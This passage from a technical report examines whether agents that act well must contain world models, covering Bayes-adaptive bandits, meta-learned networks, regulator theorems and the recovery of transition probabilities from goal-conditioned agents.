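Problems of this kind are called *Bayes-adaptive*, a term in the title of Michael Duff's 2002 thesis on optimal learning. Summing the belief over s gives a probability for each θ. Each θ stands for a complete set of transition and observation probabilities, so the belief state now includes a distribution over world models.

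For example, suppose the agent facing the tiger doesn't know whether listening is right 85 or 65 percent of the time and at first gives each an even chance. The hidden state has four possible values, one for each combination of side and accuracy. Two successive sounds agree with probability 0.745 at the higher accuracy and 0.545 at the lower. If the first two sounds agree, the probability of the higher accuracy rises to 0.58. If they disagree, it falls to 0.36. The agent learns about Z by the same rule it uses to track the tiger.

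It still needs some fixed knowledge of which accuracies are possible, how likely each was at the start, and what each implies about the sounds. Without that knowledge, the four probabilities can't be interpreted. An agent can also handle unknown dynamics without enlarging the belief. In Six and colleagues' system, a language model writes the world model as a program, and the belief covers only the state, with uncertainty about the dynamics kept outside it. When the candidate programs generated so far predict different results for an action, Six and colleagues pass those cases to the language model as places where the program may need revision.

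### A two-armed bandit

A Bayes-adaptive belief contains knowledge of the dynamics by construction, but an agent may not need the whole belief to act optimally. The standard example is a *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with two arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with unknown probability θ_1 and otherwise nothing, and arm 2 does the same with unknown probability θ_2. At the start, all values of θ_1 and θ_2 between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

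The belief about each arm is then a Beta distribution over the possible values of θ, defined by two numbers, α and β. Both start at 1. A win adds 1 to α, a loss adds 1 to β, and the probability that the next pull wins is α / (α + β). After three wins and a loss, the distribution is Beta(4, 2) and the next pull wins with probability 2/3. Four numbers therefore specify the entire belief about both arms and are enough to predict the next pull of either one.

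We find the best choice by working backward, as in any POMDP, with the four counts as the belief. For example, in a game of three pulls without discounting, the arms start out equal, so the agent can pull arm 1 first.

- If it wins, pulling arm 1 again is worth 1.33 over the remaining two pulls, and switching is worth 1.17.
- If it loses, switching to arm 2 is worth 1.00, and staying is worth 0.83.

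For the last pull, the agent should choose whichever arm is more likely to pay:

| First two results | Belief about arm 1 | Belief about arm 2 | Last pull | Chance that it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on 1, win on 1 | Beta(3, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | Arm 1 | 3/4 |
| Win on 1, loss on 1 | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | Arm 2 (tied with 1) | 1/2 |
| Loss on 1, win on 2 | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(2, 1) | Arm 2 | 2/3 |
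| Loss on 1, loss on 2 | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(1, 2) | Arm 1 (tied with 2) | 1/3 |

The agent stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss. This rule earns 1.67 on average, the most any agent can earn. To follow it, the agent needs to remember only which arm to pull next. Before the last pull, an agent that remembers only "arm 1" may have a 75 percent or a 33 percent chance of winning, and it cannot tell which. The rule is also optimal for every starting belief of the form Beta(a, a), from near certainty that both arms are fair to near certainty that each arm either always wins or always loses. So an optimal agent in a Bayes-adaptive problem need not hold the distribution over world models that defines the problem.

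An agent needs more memory in longer games. In a four-pull game, an agent that wins twice on arm 1 and then loses should stay, because that arm still has a 3/5 probability of winning, but the simple rule would switch. The full belief always contains more than the next choice requires, however. Before the last pull of a 20-pull game, there are 1,540 possible combinations of counts, but the best choice depends only on which arm has the better average.

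### Networks trained on many bandits

The best-known test of whether neural networks trained on such problems come to hold the full belief uses *meta-learning*. In meta-learning, a network with memory plays many short games, each with freshly drawn parameters. The network's weights stay fixed during a game, so it can adapt only through its memory. Training rewards average performance over all the draws, which is what a Bayes-optimal agent maximizes.

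In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next observation, such as the next flip of a coin with unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, where the network learned from reward. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks per task. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimum.

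They then compared the networks' memories with the optimal agent's counts by fitting two flexible maps, one from network states to counts and one from counts to network states. For each map, they measured how closely the mapped states matched the real ones, and whether the receiving agent, started from a mapped state, would produce the same output as the other agent. This is a stronger test than an ordinary probe because it also checks what the agent does with the state.

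Mapping the networks into the optimal agent worked well, but the reverse often did not. When the researchers computed a network state from the counts and put it into the network, the output was sometimes noticeably wrong. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may store them differently, and nothing in its training discourages this.

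The state maps are also weaker evidence because networks with random, untrained weights often matched the states about as well as trained ones. This is probably because a large random network sends nearly every history to a different state, so a flexible map can count the wins and losses from that state itself. The trained networks differed mainly in their outputs. In the prediction tasks, they output the probabilities that a distribution over world models implies, as they had been trained to do. In the bandit tasks, they output choices of arm, which are much weaker evidence that reward alone had led them to hold such a distribution.

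*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) later altered the training procedure so that agents became sensitive to risk, or acted differently when they recognized that they lacked knowledge. Bayes-optimal behavior therefore results from the training objective, and memory alone does not guarantee it.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-way test to a wider set of problems, including bandits whose payout rates change and several versions of the tiger problem. It compared networks that learned only from reward with networks of the same design that also learned to predict the next observation and reward. Both kinds earned near-optimal reward in most tasks. But the states of the reward-only networks were consistently harder to reconstruct from the correct belief, which suggests that these networks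 kept details of the history that the belief leaves out. The states of the predicting networks were closer to a compact belief.

Prediction also improved performance on the hardest tasks. In one, only one of ten arms is good, and an eleventh pays little but its payout identifies the good arm. The reward-only networks learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not use the information consistently, while the predicting networks found the optimal policy. In another test, Kuo and colleagues trained networks on a moving-tiger task with a listening accuracy of 0.7, then raised the accuracy to 0.8. The predicting networks averaged −15.9, close to the optimum, and the reward-only networks averaged −25.6. The predicting networks may not have detected the change in accuracy, since a rule suited to one accuracy can remain good at another, as the tiger counter does.

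The predicting networks learned to forecast observations and rewards, so they had at least a one-step predictor by design. The experiment therefore cannot show that a belief state gives rise to a world model. It is better evidence for the reverse. Learning to predict apparently made the memory resemble a belief, since the match with the correct belief did not improve when Kuo and colleagues let the reward signal shape the memory as well.

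## Regulator theorems and what they call a model

Kuo and colleagues' finding depends on how a network is trained. An older line of work in cybernetics and control theory aims to prove that, regardless of training, anything that controls a system well enough must be, or must contain, a model of that system. In these proofs, a *regulator* is whatever does the controlling, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a brain. Four such results matter here, and each uses "model" to mean something different.

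### An action that depends on the state

The best-known regulator theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), the paper has more than 1,700 citations, and readers still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state s, the regulator takes an action a, and s and a together determine an outcome z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves lower entropy.

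Suppose an optimal regulator, in some state, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. If those outcomes have overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the regulator could favor the first action slightly more and make them 0.7 and 0.3, lowering the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. The regulator was therefore not optimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome, and a designer can keep one and drop the rest. This leaves a function h that gives one action for each state, a = h(s). Conant and Ashby describe this as the simplest optimal regulator, and they count it as a model because its actions are the system's states mapped by h. They concede that other optimal regulators may not be models, but regard those as unnecessarily complex.

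In this report's terms, h is an action readout applied to a fully visible state. It involves no belief, because the regulator in the proof responds to s directly, and no transition probabilities, because the proof doesn't depend on how one state leads to the next. At most h is a state estimate, and it may not even be that, because it can be constant. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golfer on ground sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole at any angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator holds the putter at one angle wherever the hole is. A constant is a function of the state, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the putter's angle is a model of the hole's location.

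Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. If the agent in the tiger problem could see the tiger, it could make the outcome perfectly predictable by always opening the other door or by always opening the tiger's. One reader of a later post on the theorem made the same objection, using the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage, where a regulator that does nothing gets a very predictable result. Another reader answered that Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as low entropy and never claimed it meant good results. That is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to apply the theorem to agents that pursue goals.

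The theorem comes closest to dynamics when the regulator and the system respond to the same disturbance. Suppose snow delays aircraft, and a control tower can observe the snow but not the aircraft. If σ gives the state of the traffic for each kind of weather, the simplest optimal tower responds to weather i with the action h(σ(i)). It acts as if it had worked out how the weather affects the traffic and then responded to the traffic. But a printed list that pairs weather with actions would behave the same way, and if h is constant, σ is again irrelevant.

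People have nevertheless drawn strong conclusions from the theorem. Conant and Ashby stated as a corollary that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. Thobani lists later examples. In 2013 the psychologist Martin Seligman and three coauthors cited the theorem as proof that the brain needs an internal model, meaning one that can simulate possible futures. In 2020 the roboticist Christopher Atkeson, in advice to new graduate students, cited it for the claim that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. Simulating possible futures requires predictions about several actions in the same state, but the function h gives only one action per state and no predictions.

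### A memory that separates beliefs

In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on an AI alignment research forum, Wentworth (2021) calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper, and then tries to prove a result closer to the one they describe.

The first repair is to show the regulator only data X, which may leave the state S uncertain. The regulator also now maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The expected utility of an action depends on the data only through the posterior P(S = s | X = x), which is a belief in the sense used here. Two data values with the same posterior therefore pose the same decision problem, and a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. This is the classical POMDP theorem for a single decision, and it has the same limit. It constrains how the regulator's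 outputs depend on its inputs but not how the regulator works internally, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) therefore calls the result behavioral and not structural.

Wentworth's second repair does constrain the inside. The regulator receives X and stores a summary M. It then loses access to X and receives further data Y. Y settles which "game" the regulator is playing, meaning how its action and the state will combine to produce an outcome. The regulator must choose its action from M and Y alone. The theorem has four conditions:

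- The regulator makes the decisions with the highest expected utility.
- Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to carry some of it forward to the moment of decision.
- Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The possible games are varied enough that whenever two values of X give different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one game.

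For each value x, let the regulator's strategy be the list of its best actions, one for each possible y. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one best strategy. If two values of X give the same posterior, the decision problems are identical and so are the strategies. If the posteriors differ, the fourth condition guarantees that the strategies differ for some y. The regulator has nothing left of X except M, so it can follow two different strategies only if it has stored two different summaries. Different posteriors therefore require different values of M. Where the posteriors are the same, storing different summaries would waste information, which the third condition rules out. Writing b_x for the posterior given x, the conclusion is that

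M(x) = M(x') exactly when b_x = b_x'

Wentworth describes M as isomorphic to the posterior. In the terms used here, it is belief-equivalent memory.

A variant of the tiger problem shows why the games matter. An agent hears three sounds, each correct 85 percent of the time, and must then open a door or walk away with nothing. The prize is worth 10. The agent learns the penalty for meeting the tiger, either 30 or 100, only after the last sound.

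| Sounds from the left | Chance that the tiger is on the left | Best action if the penalty is 30 | Best action if the penalty is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.995 | Open right door | Open right door |
| 2 | 0.85 | Open right door | Walk away |
| 1 | 0.15 | Open left door | Walk away |
| 0 | 0.005 | Open left door | Open left door |

There are eight possible sequences of sounds but only four beliefs, and each belief calls for a different pair of actions. An optimal agent therefore needs at least four memory values, one for each belief. If the penalty were always 30, two values would be enough, because the agent would need to remember only which side had produced more sounds.

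The theorem is thus about beliefs, and Wentworth overstates it slightly by writing that M has to store exactly the posterior. A forum user called paulom objected in a comment that many different systems lead to the same M, so nobody could recover the posterior from M alone. The possible values of M are just an arbitrary set with the right number of members. M together with the optimal strategies does determine the posterior, so in paulom's view the whole regulator encodes it. paulom's post *Natural Abstraction* (2023) works this out formally.

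In the example, M could be the labels A, B, C and D, and the same labels would work equally well at other listening accuracies. With only two penalties, the strategies don't determine the posterior either, since every accuracy between 75 and 91 percent gives the same table of actions. Wentworth's fourth condition requires enough games to tell the beliefs apart, but recovering the probabilities takes many more. If the penalty could be any amount, an agent that had heard two sounds from the left and one from the right would open the right-hand door at penalties up to 56.7 and walk away above that. Someone who knew the value of the prize could then calculate the agent's belief as 56.7/66.7, or 0.85.

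The comment calls what one recovers the system's "transition function", which is easy to confuse with T. In paulom's setting, this function maps data to the probabilities of the system's states, so it contains no actions and no next step. In the tiger variant, the recovered belief of 0.85 happens to equal the accuracy of listening, so the outsider also learns something about Z. Richens and colleagues later used a similar variety of tasks to recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices.

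The theorem also depends on the memory being large enough for optimal decisions. A smaller memory may hold something other than a blurred version of the belief. In a simpler setting, where the agent observes everything relevant and must then compress it, paulom gives a task for which the best three-value memory and the best four-value memory have no information in common.

### From the theorem to trained networks

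One reader took Wentworth's post much further, concluding that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". Wentworth replied that the outline was basically correct, but that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully deciding which part plays which role. The choice of roles determines what kind of "model" the conclusion is about.

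Suppose X is what a recurrent network has observed so far in an episode, M is its internal state, Y is its next observation, and S is the environment's current state. The theorem then concerns memory that distinguishes beliefs about the current state. It doesn't address whether the network knows the environment's dynamics.

Another commenter suggested a different assignment, in which X is the training data, M is the network's weights and Y is a new input after training. S is then whatever the training data gave evidence about. If S includes the dynamics, the theorem's conclusion is that the weights distinguish sets of training data exactly as a posterior over the dynamics would. That is a belief about world models, as in Bayes-adaptive problems, and it is the best case for the reader's inference. But the fourth condition becomes very demanding, because the tasks must be so varied that every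 change in what the data imply about the dynamics changes the best action in at least one task. A single task can fall far short of this, since the same tiger counter is optimal across a range of listening accuracies.

The reader anticipated part of this problem and suggested that a network would store whatever had mattered to its performance so far in training. This weaker claim is plausible, but it makes the content of the "model" depend on the training tasks, so a network trained on one task might store very little about its environment.

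The condition that storage is penalized is a bigger problem, because ordinary training has no penalty for each bit a network remembers. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues, and the reward-only networks of Kuo and colleagues, apparently stored more than they needed. Without this condition, half of the proof still holds, and it shows that an optimal network's memory must distinguish any two beliefs that call for different strategies. But a complete recording of everything the network has seen would do that too. The proof then shows only that an optimal network keeps the evidence it will need, which is much weaker than showing that it has an internal model of the environment. Real networks are also rarely optimal, and Wentworth's proof doesn't cover agents that are only close to optimal.

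Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem does not provide a prediction readout. The agent in the three-sound game needs four labels and a list of actions, and neither would let it calculate how likely the next sound is to agree with the last. Wentworth seems to have had a similar gap in mind when describing the theorem, in the same exchange, as a side project to the more promising question of when a regulator's model mirrors the system's structure and not only its input-output behavior.

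### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo and colleagues, whose 2021 paper included the counter that can be read as a Bayesian reasoner, ask when an observer can consistently describe a machine's internal states as beliefs, rather than what the machine must contain.

The observer has to supply two things. One is an *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns to each internal state m a probability distribution ψ_m over the hidden states of some environment. The other is a description of that environment, in the form of the probability κ(s', o | s) that state s changes to s' and produces observation o. Apart from the missing action, κ has the same entries as the matrices M_o from which one can derive the dynamics when the update rule is known. For a machine with a deterministic update rule u, the description is consistent if

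ψ_{u(m,o)}(s') = Σ_s κ(s', o | s) ψ_m(s) / P(o | m)

for every internal state m and every observation o that has a nonzero probability under the interpretation. P(o | m) is that probability. The equation requires that two procedures agree. One can let the machine update and then look up the belief assigned to its new state, or one can look up the belief assigned to its old state and then apply Bayes' rule.

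The actual environment doesn't appear in this equation. A machine can therefore have a consistent interpretation on which all its beliefs are false. After an observation that has zero probability under the interpretation, any new belief is acceptable. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which the hidden state has only one possible value. But consistency does limit which beliefs an observer can assign. If a machine is so random that any observation might take it from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations give it the same belief in every state.

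In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use this idea to prove that every good regulator has a model. They add actions and simplify beliefs from probabilities to sets of states the environment might be in. The observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a nonempty subset K that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The belief assigned to an agent state m is the set of environment states that K pairs with m.

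The theorem is that an agent regulates in this sense exactly when its assigned beliefs satisfy two requirements. In every internal state, all the environment states the agent considers possible must satisfy the goal. After each action and observation, the new belief must include every state that is possible given the old belief and the observation. It may also include others, so the agent is allowed to forget. The proof is short because "the pair never leaves K" and "the next environment state is always in the next belief" are the same condition.

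Take a thermostat in a house where the temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one degree when it is off. After each step a sensor reports "cold" below 20 degrees and "warm" at 20 or above. The thermostat switches the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm", and the goal is to stay between 18 and 21 degrees. Several choices of K meet the definition, including these two:

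| State of the thermostat | Assigned belief with the smallest K | Assigned belief with the largest K |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 19 degrees | 18, 19 or 20 degrees |
| Heater off | 20 degrees | 19, 20 or 21 degrees |

Both columns update consistently. In the last column, for example, the belief assigned to "heater on" is that the temperature is 18, 19 or 20 degrees, so the next temperature is 19, 20 or 21. A report of "warm" rules out 19, and the belief assigned to "heater off" includes the other two. One observer can therefore describe the thermostat as certain of the temperature and another as unsure, and nothing in the thermostat determines which description is right.

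The theorem does identify a real fit between thermostat and house. If someone wired the thermostat backwards, no suitable K would exist, and the observer could not describe it as a regulator. But only the observer's calculations include the fact that the heater adds one degree per step. The same thermostat would also regulate a house where the temperature changes by half a degree per step, and an observer could interpret it as having a model of that house instead. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that such a model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and that the environment it describes need not be the real one.

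They also accept that the model may be trivial, as it is for a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can assign the doorstop an elaborate environment and a belief about that environment, but the belief never changes. At the other extreme is a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, whose assigned beliefs would change with what the detective finds out. Because the model may be trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building one.

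This theorem gives the most general support available for the view that belief updating is a kind of model, since it covers every successful regulator that fits the definitions. But because those definitions include doorstops, the theorem cannot show that a capable agent contains something a doorstop lacks. The relevant difference would be how much an agent's beliefs change with the evidence, which the theorem does not measure. The assigned beliefs can also be coarser than a true belief state, since agents may forget, and the observer supplies the dynamics.

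### A controller that reproduces a signal

The *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham developed for linear systems in the 1970s, does concern dynamics. It applies to controllers that must cancel an external disturbance.

For example, suppose that the disturbance d alternates between two values of equal size and opposite sign, so that d_{t+1} = −d_t. The controller adds an output c to it and observes only the error that remains, e_t = d_t + c_t. When the cancellation is perfect, the error is zero and the controller receives no further information about the disturbance, yet it has to go on producing an alternating output. At zero error its update rule must therefore be c_{t+1} = −c_t, which is the rule that the disturbance follows. One controller that works is

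c_{t+1} = −c_t + e_t

It removes the error after one step, whatever the size of the disturbance. But if the disturbance is a constant 3, the same controller settles on an output of 3 and leaves an error of 6, twice the error with no controller. Cancelling constant disturbances takes a different rule, such as c_{t+1} = c_t − e_t. Here, unlike in the tiger counter example, a change in the world's dynamics requires a change in the agent.

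Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate the principle in a general form. One system models another if there is a map μ from the states of the second onto the states of the first that preserves how they change:

μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x)

In the example, μ reverses the sign of the disturbance. Conant and Ashby's h also maps states of the system to states of the regulator, but they don't require it to preserve change over time.

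The proof needs strong assumptions, which Baltieri and colleagues spell out:

- The source of the disturbance runs by itself, unaffected by the controller or by the *plant*, which is the thing under control. The controller observes the plant.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and remains there.
- Once it is there, the controller's next state no longer depends on what it observes.
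- Once it is there, each state of the source occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

From the first three assumptions, they prove that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and itself. The fourth lets them conclude that it models the source of the disturbance, which is the traditional form of the principle. They find the fourth assumption hard to motivate and point out that many good controllers violate the third. A thermostat that keeps a drafty room between 18 and 21 degrees has to keep responding to its sensor even while the room is within that range, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

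The result depends heavily on the third assumption. If a controller must succeed without using its observations, its state and update rule must already contain whatever information it needs about the future of the disturbance. A controller that could measure each value of the disturbance in time to cancel it would not need such a rule.

Baltieri and colleagues also prove that whenever a controller models its source in this sense, an observer can consistently interpret the controller as holding beliefs about the source. In the example, an output of −1 stands for the belief that the disturbance is currently 1. These beliefs move forward from step to step, but no observation changes them. The settled controller is therefore nearly the opposite of the tiger counter, whose beliefs change only when a sound arrives.

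Thobani argues that even this notion of a model is too permissive. One example is the suspension spring of a bicycle that rides over bumps onto level ground. The spring's length corresponds exactly to the height of the terrain, and the system can be described so that it meets the assumptions of a 2018 version of the principle. But the spring follows the terrain only because the terrain pushes on it, and if detached from the bicycle, it could not be used to predict the ground ahead. In another example, a wave throws a rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and steady radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock. The rock's position shows whether the first wave was high or low, and the clock shows how much time has passed. Since the waves alternate between high and low, one can group the rock's states so that they match every later wave. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must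 make predictions that some agent uses to guide its behavior.

The rock is the weaker counterexample because it depends on grouping the rock's states by the waves they accompany, which nobody could do without already knowing how the waves behave. The spring is better because its length is an ordinary physical quantity. However, the spring counts as successful only on level ground, where the terrain's height no longer changes, so the dynamics it mirrors there are those of a constant.

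The controller for alternating disturbances does better on Thobani's test. If an engineer disconnects it from the disturbance and holds the error input at zero, it continues to generate the alternating signal, which it uses to do its job. The knowledge of dynamics is therefore in the controller and not just in an observer's description, but it is knowledge of a process that the controller cannot influence. A world model in the sense used here must also predict the results of different actions, and the internal model principle doesn't require a controller to be able to compare even two actions.

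## Recovering transition probabilities from agents that achieve many goals

An agent that pursues many different goals has to compare actions constantly, unlike a controller that only cancels a disturbance, and its choices can reveal how the environment responds to its actions. Richens and colleagues prove that a researcher can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the choices of any agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals, regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

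### The environment, the agent and its goals

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change ("stationary"), and the agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions ("communicating").

The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, which means that it takes a goal and a history and always returns the same action for the same pair. A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine simple goals into sequences, which the agent must complete in order, and into either-or goals, which let it choose between sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The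 *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 80 percent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 must succeed at least 40 percent of the time.

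### Reading a probability from a choice

Take the four squares in a row from Kaelbling and colleagues' example, where the command EAST moves the robot east with probability 0.9, but suppose that the robot can now see which square it is in. A researcher who doesn't know the 0.9 can find it by giving the robot this either-or goal:

- Go EAST first. Then travel to the first square and try EAST there, ten times in all, reaching the second square on *at most k* of the tries.
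- Go WEST first. Then make the same ten tries, reaching the second square on *more than k* of them.

The first command has no effect on the tries and only shows which alternative the robot has chosen. After that, the robot can't influence the count, because the goal requires EAST on every try. It can always get back to the first square, so it will complete all ten tries in either case. The best it can do is to choose the likelier alternative at the start, which amounts to a bet on the number of successes. That number follows the binomial distribution:

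| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better first command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | WEST |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | WEST |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | EAST |

A perfect robot switches from WEST to EAST at k = 9, the median number of successes. If the probability were 0.8, it would switch at 8. So a researcher who sees a perfect robot switch at 9 can conclude that the probability is between 0.84 and 0.93. With 100 tries, the robot switches at 90, and the range narrows to about 0.894 to 0.904.

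The general procedure is the same. The researcher picks a state, an action and a possible next state, raises k until the agent switches, and divides the switch point by the number of tries. A variant subtracts one half from the switch point before dividing. Repeating this for every combination gives the whole table T. The researcher needs only the agent's first action for each goal, so the method works even if the agent's internal workings are hidden.

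### How accurate the estimate is

If the agent has a failure rate of δ at depth n, the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try adds two sub-goals (taking the action in the right state and getting the specified result), and the first command adds one more, so fifty tries make a goal of depth 101. At that depth (n = 101) and P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.07 for a failure rate of zero and 0.10 for a failure rate of 0.5.

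The failure rate matters because an imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. In the ten-try example, a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 must still go WEST at k = 8, because 0.26 is less than half of 0.74. At k = 9 either command is acceptable, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. The robot may therefore switch at 9 or at 10.

Greater depth can make up for poor performance. At a failure rate of 0.9, the bound for P = 0.5 falls from 0.22 at depth 101 to 0.07 at depth 1,001. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that usually fails must have learned accurate transition probabilities if it can keep its failure rate below 1 on long enough goals.

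The bound can be tightened for good agents. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different bet, between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. With a perfect agent, the error is then at most 1/(2(n + 1)), where n is the number of tries. For 50 tries, that is about 0.01 instead of 0.07.

The probabilities of rare transitions are harder to recover. Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of leading to some state. The chance that it never does so in 50 tries is 0.61, so a perfect agent bets on "at most 0", just as it would if the transition were impossible. An agent can therefore do perfectly well on these goals without distinguishing a small probability from zero.

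### Dynamics without beliefs

This theorem is about the dynamics, not belief states. The agent sees the state, so its belief state would assign probability 1 to what it sees. The method also doesn't depend on memory, because the agent's first action comes before there is any past to summarize. The researcher examines only one of the four parts of an agent described earlier, the action readout, which here also takes the goal as an input.

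The recovered table also covers actions the agent would not normally choose, since a goal can require any action in any state. Its content therefore meets the definition of a world model used here. The tiger counter tracks a belief without such a table.

A second theorem concerns *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. Suppose the goal is to be in the second square after one step, and the agent goes EAST. This shows that EAST is at least as likely to work as WEST, but both might work 90 percent of the time or 1 percent. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities, so the agent's choices cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1.

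The myopic agent's action both selects an alternative and affects whether that alternative succeeds, so its choice only ranks the actions. In the longer goals, the first command only places a bet on something it doesn't affect, so even a bet on a single try gives some information about the size of the probability. For example, if an agent must bet on whether EAST will work once, its choice shows whether the probability is above or below one half. That goal has a depth of three.

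### Tests on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. They used a simpler procedure with weaker guarantees, which compares runs of successes with runs of failures. The average errors were:

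| Maximum depth of the goals | Agents trained on 500 steps | Agents trained on 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents. The estimated transition probabilities were still good when an agent did well on average, which matters for the extensions to hidden states.

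The agents were model-based. Each one estimated a transition table from its experience and planned with it, although the recovery procedure used only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent has, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one. Consistent with this, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error for agents with 500 steps of experience, probably because the remaining error came from the agents' own tables.

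Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, provide the missing test, using agents that learned without a model. These agents learn *Q-values*, where Q(s, a, g) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Accurate Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) [ r(s', g) + γ V(s', g) ]

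where r(s', g) is the reward for reaching s' and V(s', g) is the expected reward from s' onward. Normally a learner uses experience of the environment to find Q. Letcher and colleagues start from a finished agent's Q-values and solve for T. Each goal supplies one equation, and for each state and action there is one unknown probability for every possible next state. In general, a random environment therefore requires at least as many goals as states. If the environment is deterministic, a single goal is enough for almost every choice of rewards, because the Q-value of an action then matches exactly one next state.

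In a random environment, more information about a single goal may not help recover the transition probabilities T. For any number of states from four up, Letcher and colleagues construct environments where the Q-values for one goal do not determine T, even if the researcher has them for every policy and every discount factor.

They also trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. They recovered the arm's dynamics with a normalized error of about 0.0001, although the Q-values themselves had an error of 0.57. They then planned inside the recovered model and achieved nearly optimal results on three goals outside the training set: a position twice as far away as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular velocity. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better also yielded more accurate models.

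This is strong evidence that an agent trained without a model can contain detailed information about the dynamics. Some of the information may have come from the form of the model that the researchers fitted rather than from the Q-values, because the theory for such continuous environments requires far more than four goals. The researchers, not the agent, also recovered the dynamics and planned with them. The agent had learned values only for its four goal positions, and the experiment doesn't show that it could have used the same information to reach a chosen velocity.

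### A model that can be recovered and a model that is used

Richens and colleagues are explicit about this limit. They prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The conference proceedings version is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The later title uses "contain" instead of "need", which is closer to what they prove if it means "contain the information".

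They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This follows from the theorem, within its assumptions, if it means that no agent can achieve long and varied goals without acquiring the transition probabilities. But the theorem doesn't imply that model-free training must fail. If such training produces an agent that achieves these goals, the agent's policy will encode the transition probabilities. The theorem also gives no reason to think that building an explicit model is the easier way to acquire them.

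A skeptic can object that the information a researcher recovers by giving an agent thousands of goals is not a model that the agent has. For example, an agent could store one number for each combination of state, action and next state, the value of k at which to switch. For trying EAST in the first square and reaching the second, the number is 9. The 20-state environment would take 2,000 numbers. Given one of the researcher's either-or goals, the agent looks up the right number, compares it with k and gives the correct first command. It also needs directions back to the square where it makes its tries, but no further knowledge of probabilities. The researcher can recover T from the agent's choices, but the agent has no way to work out that two EAST commands will take it from the first square to the third with probability 0.81.

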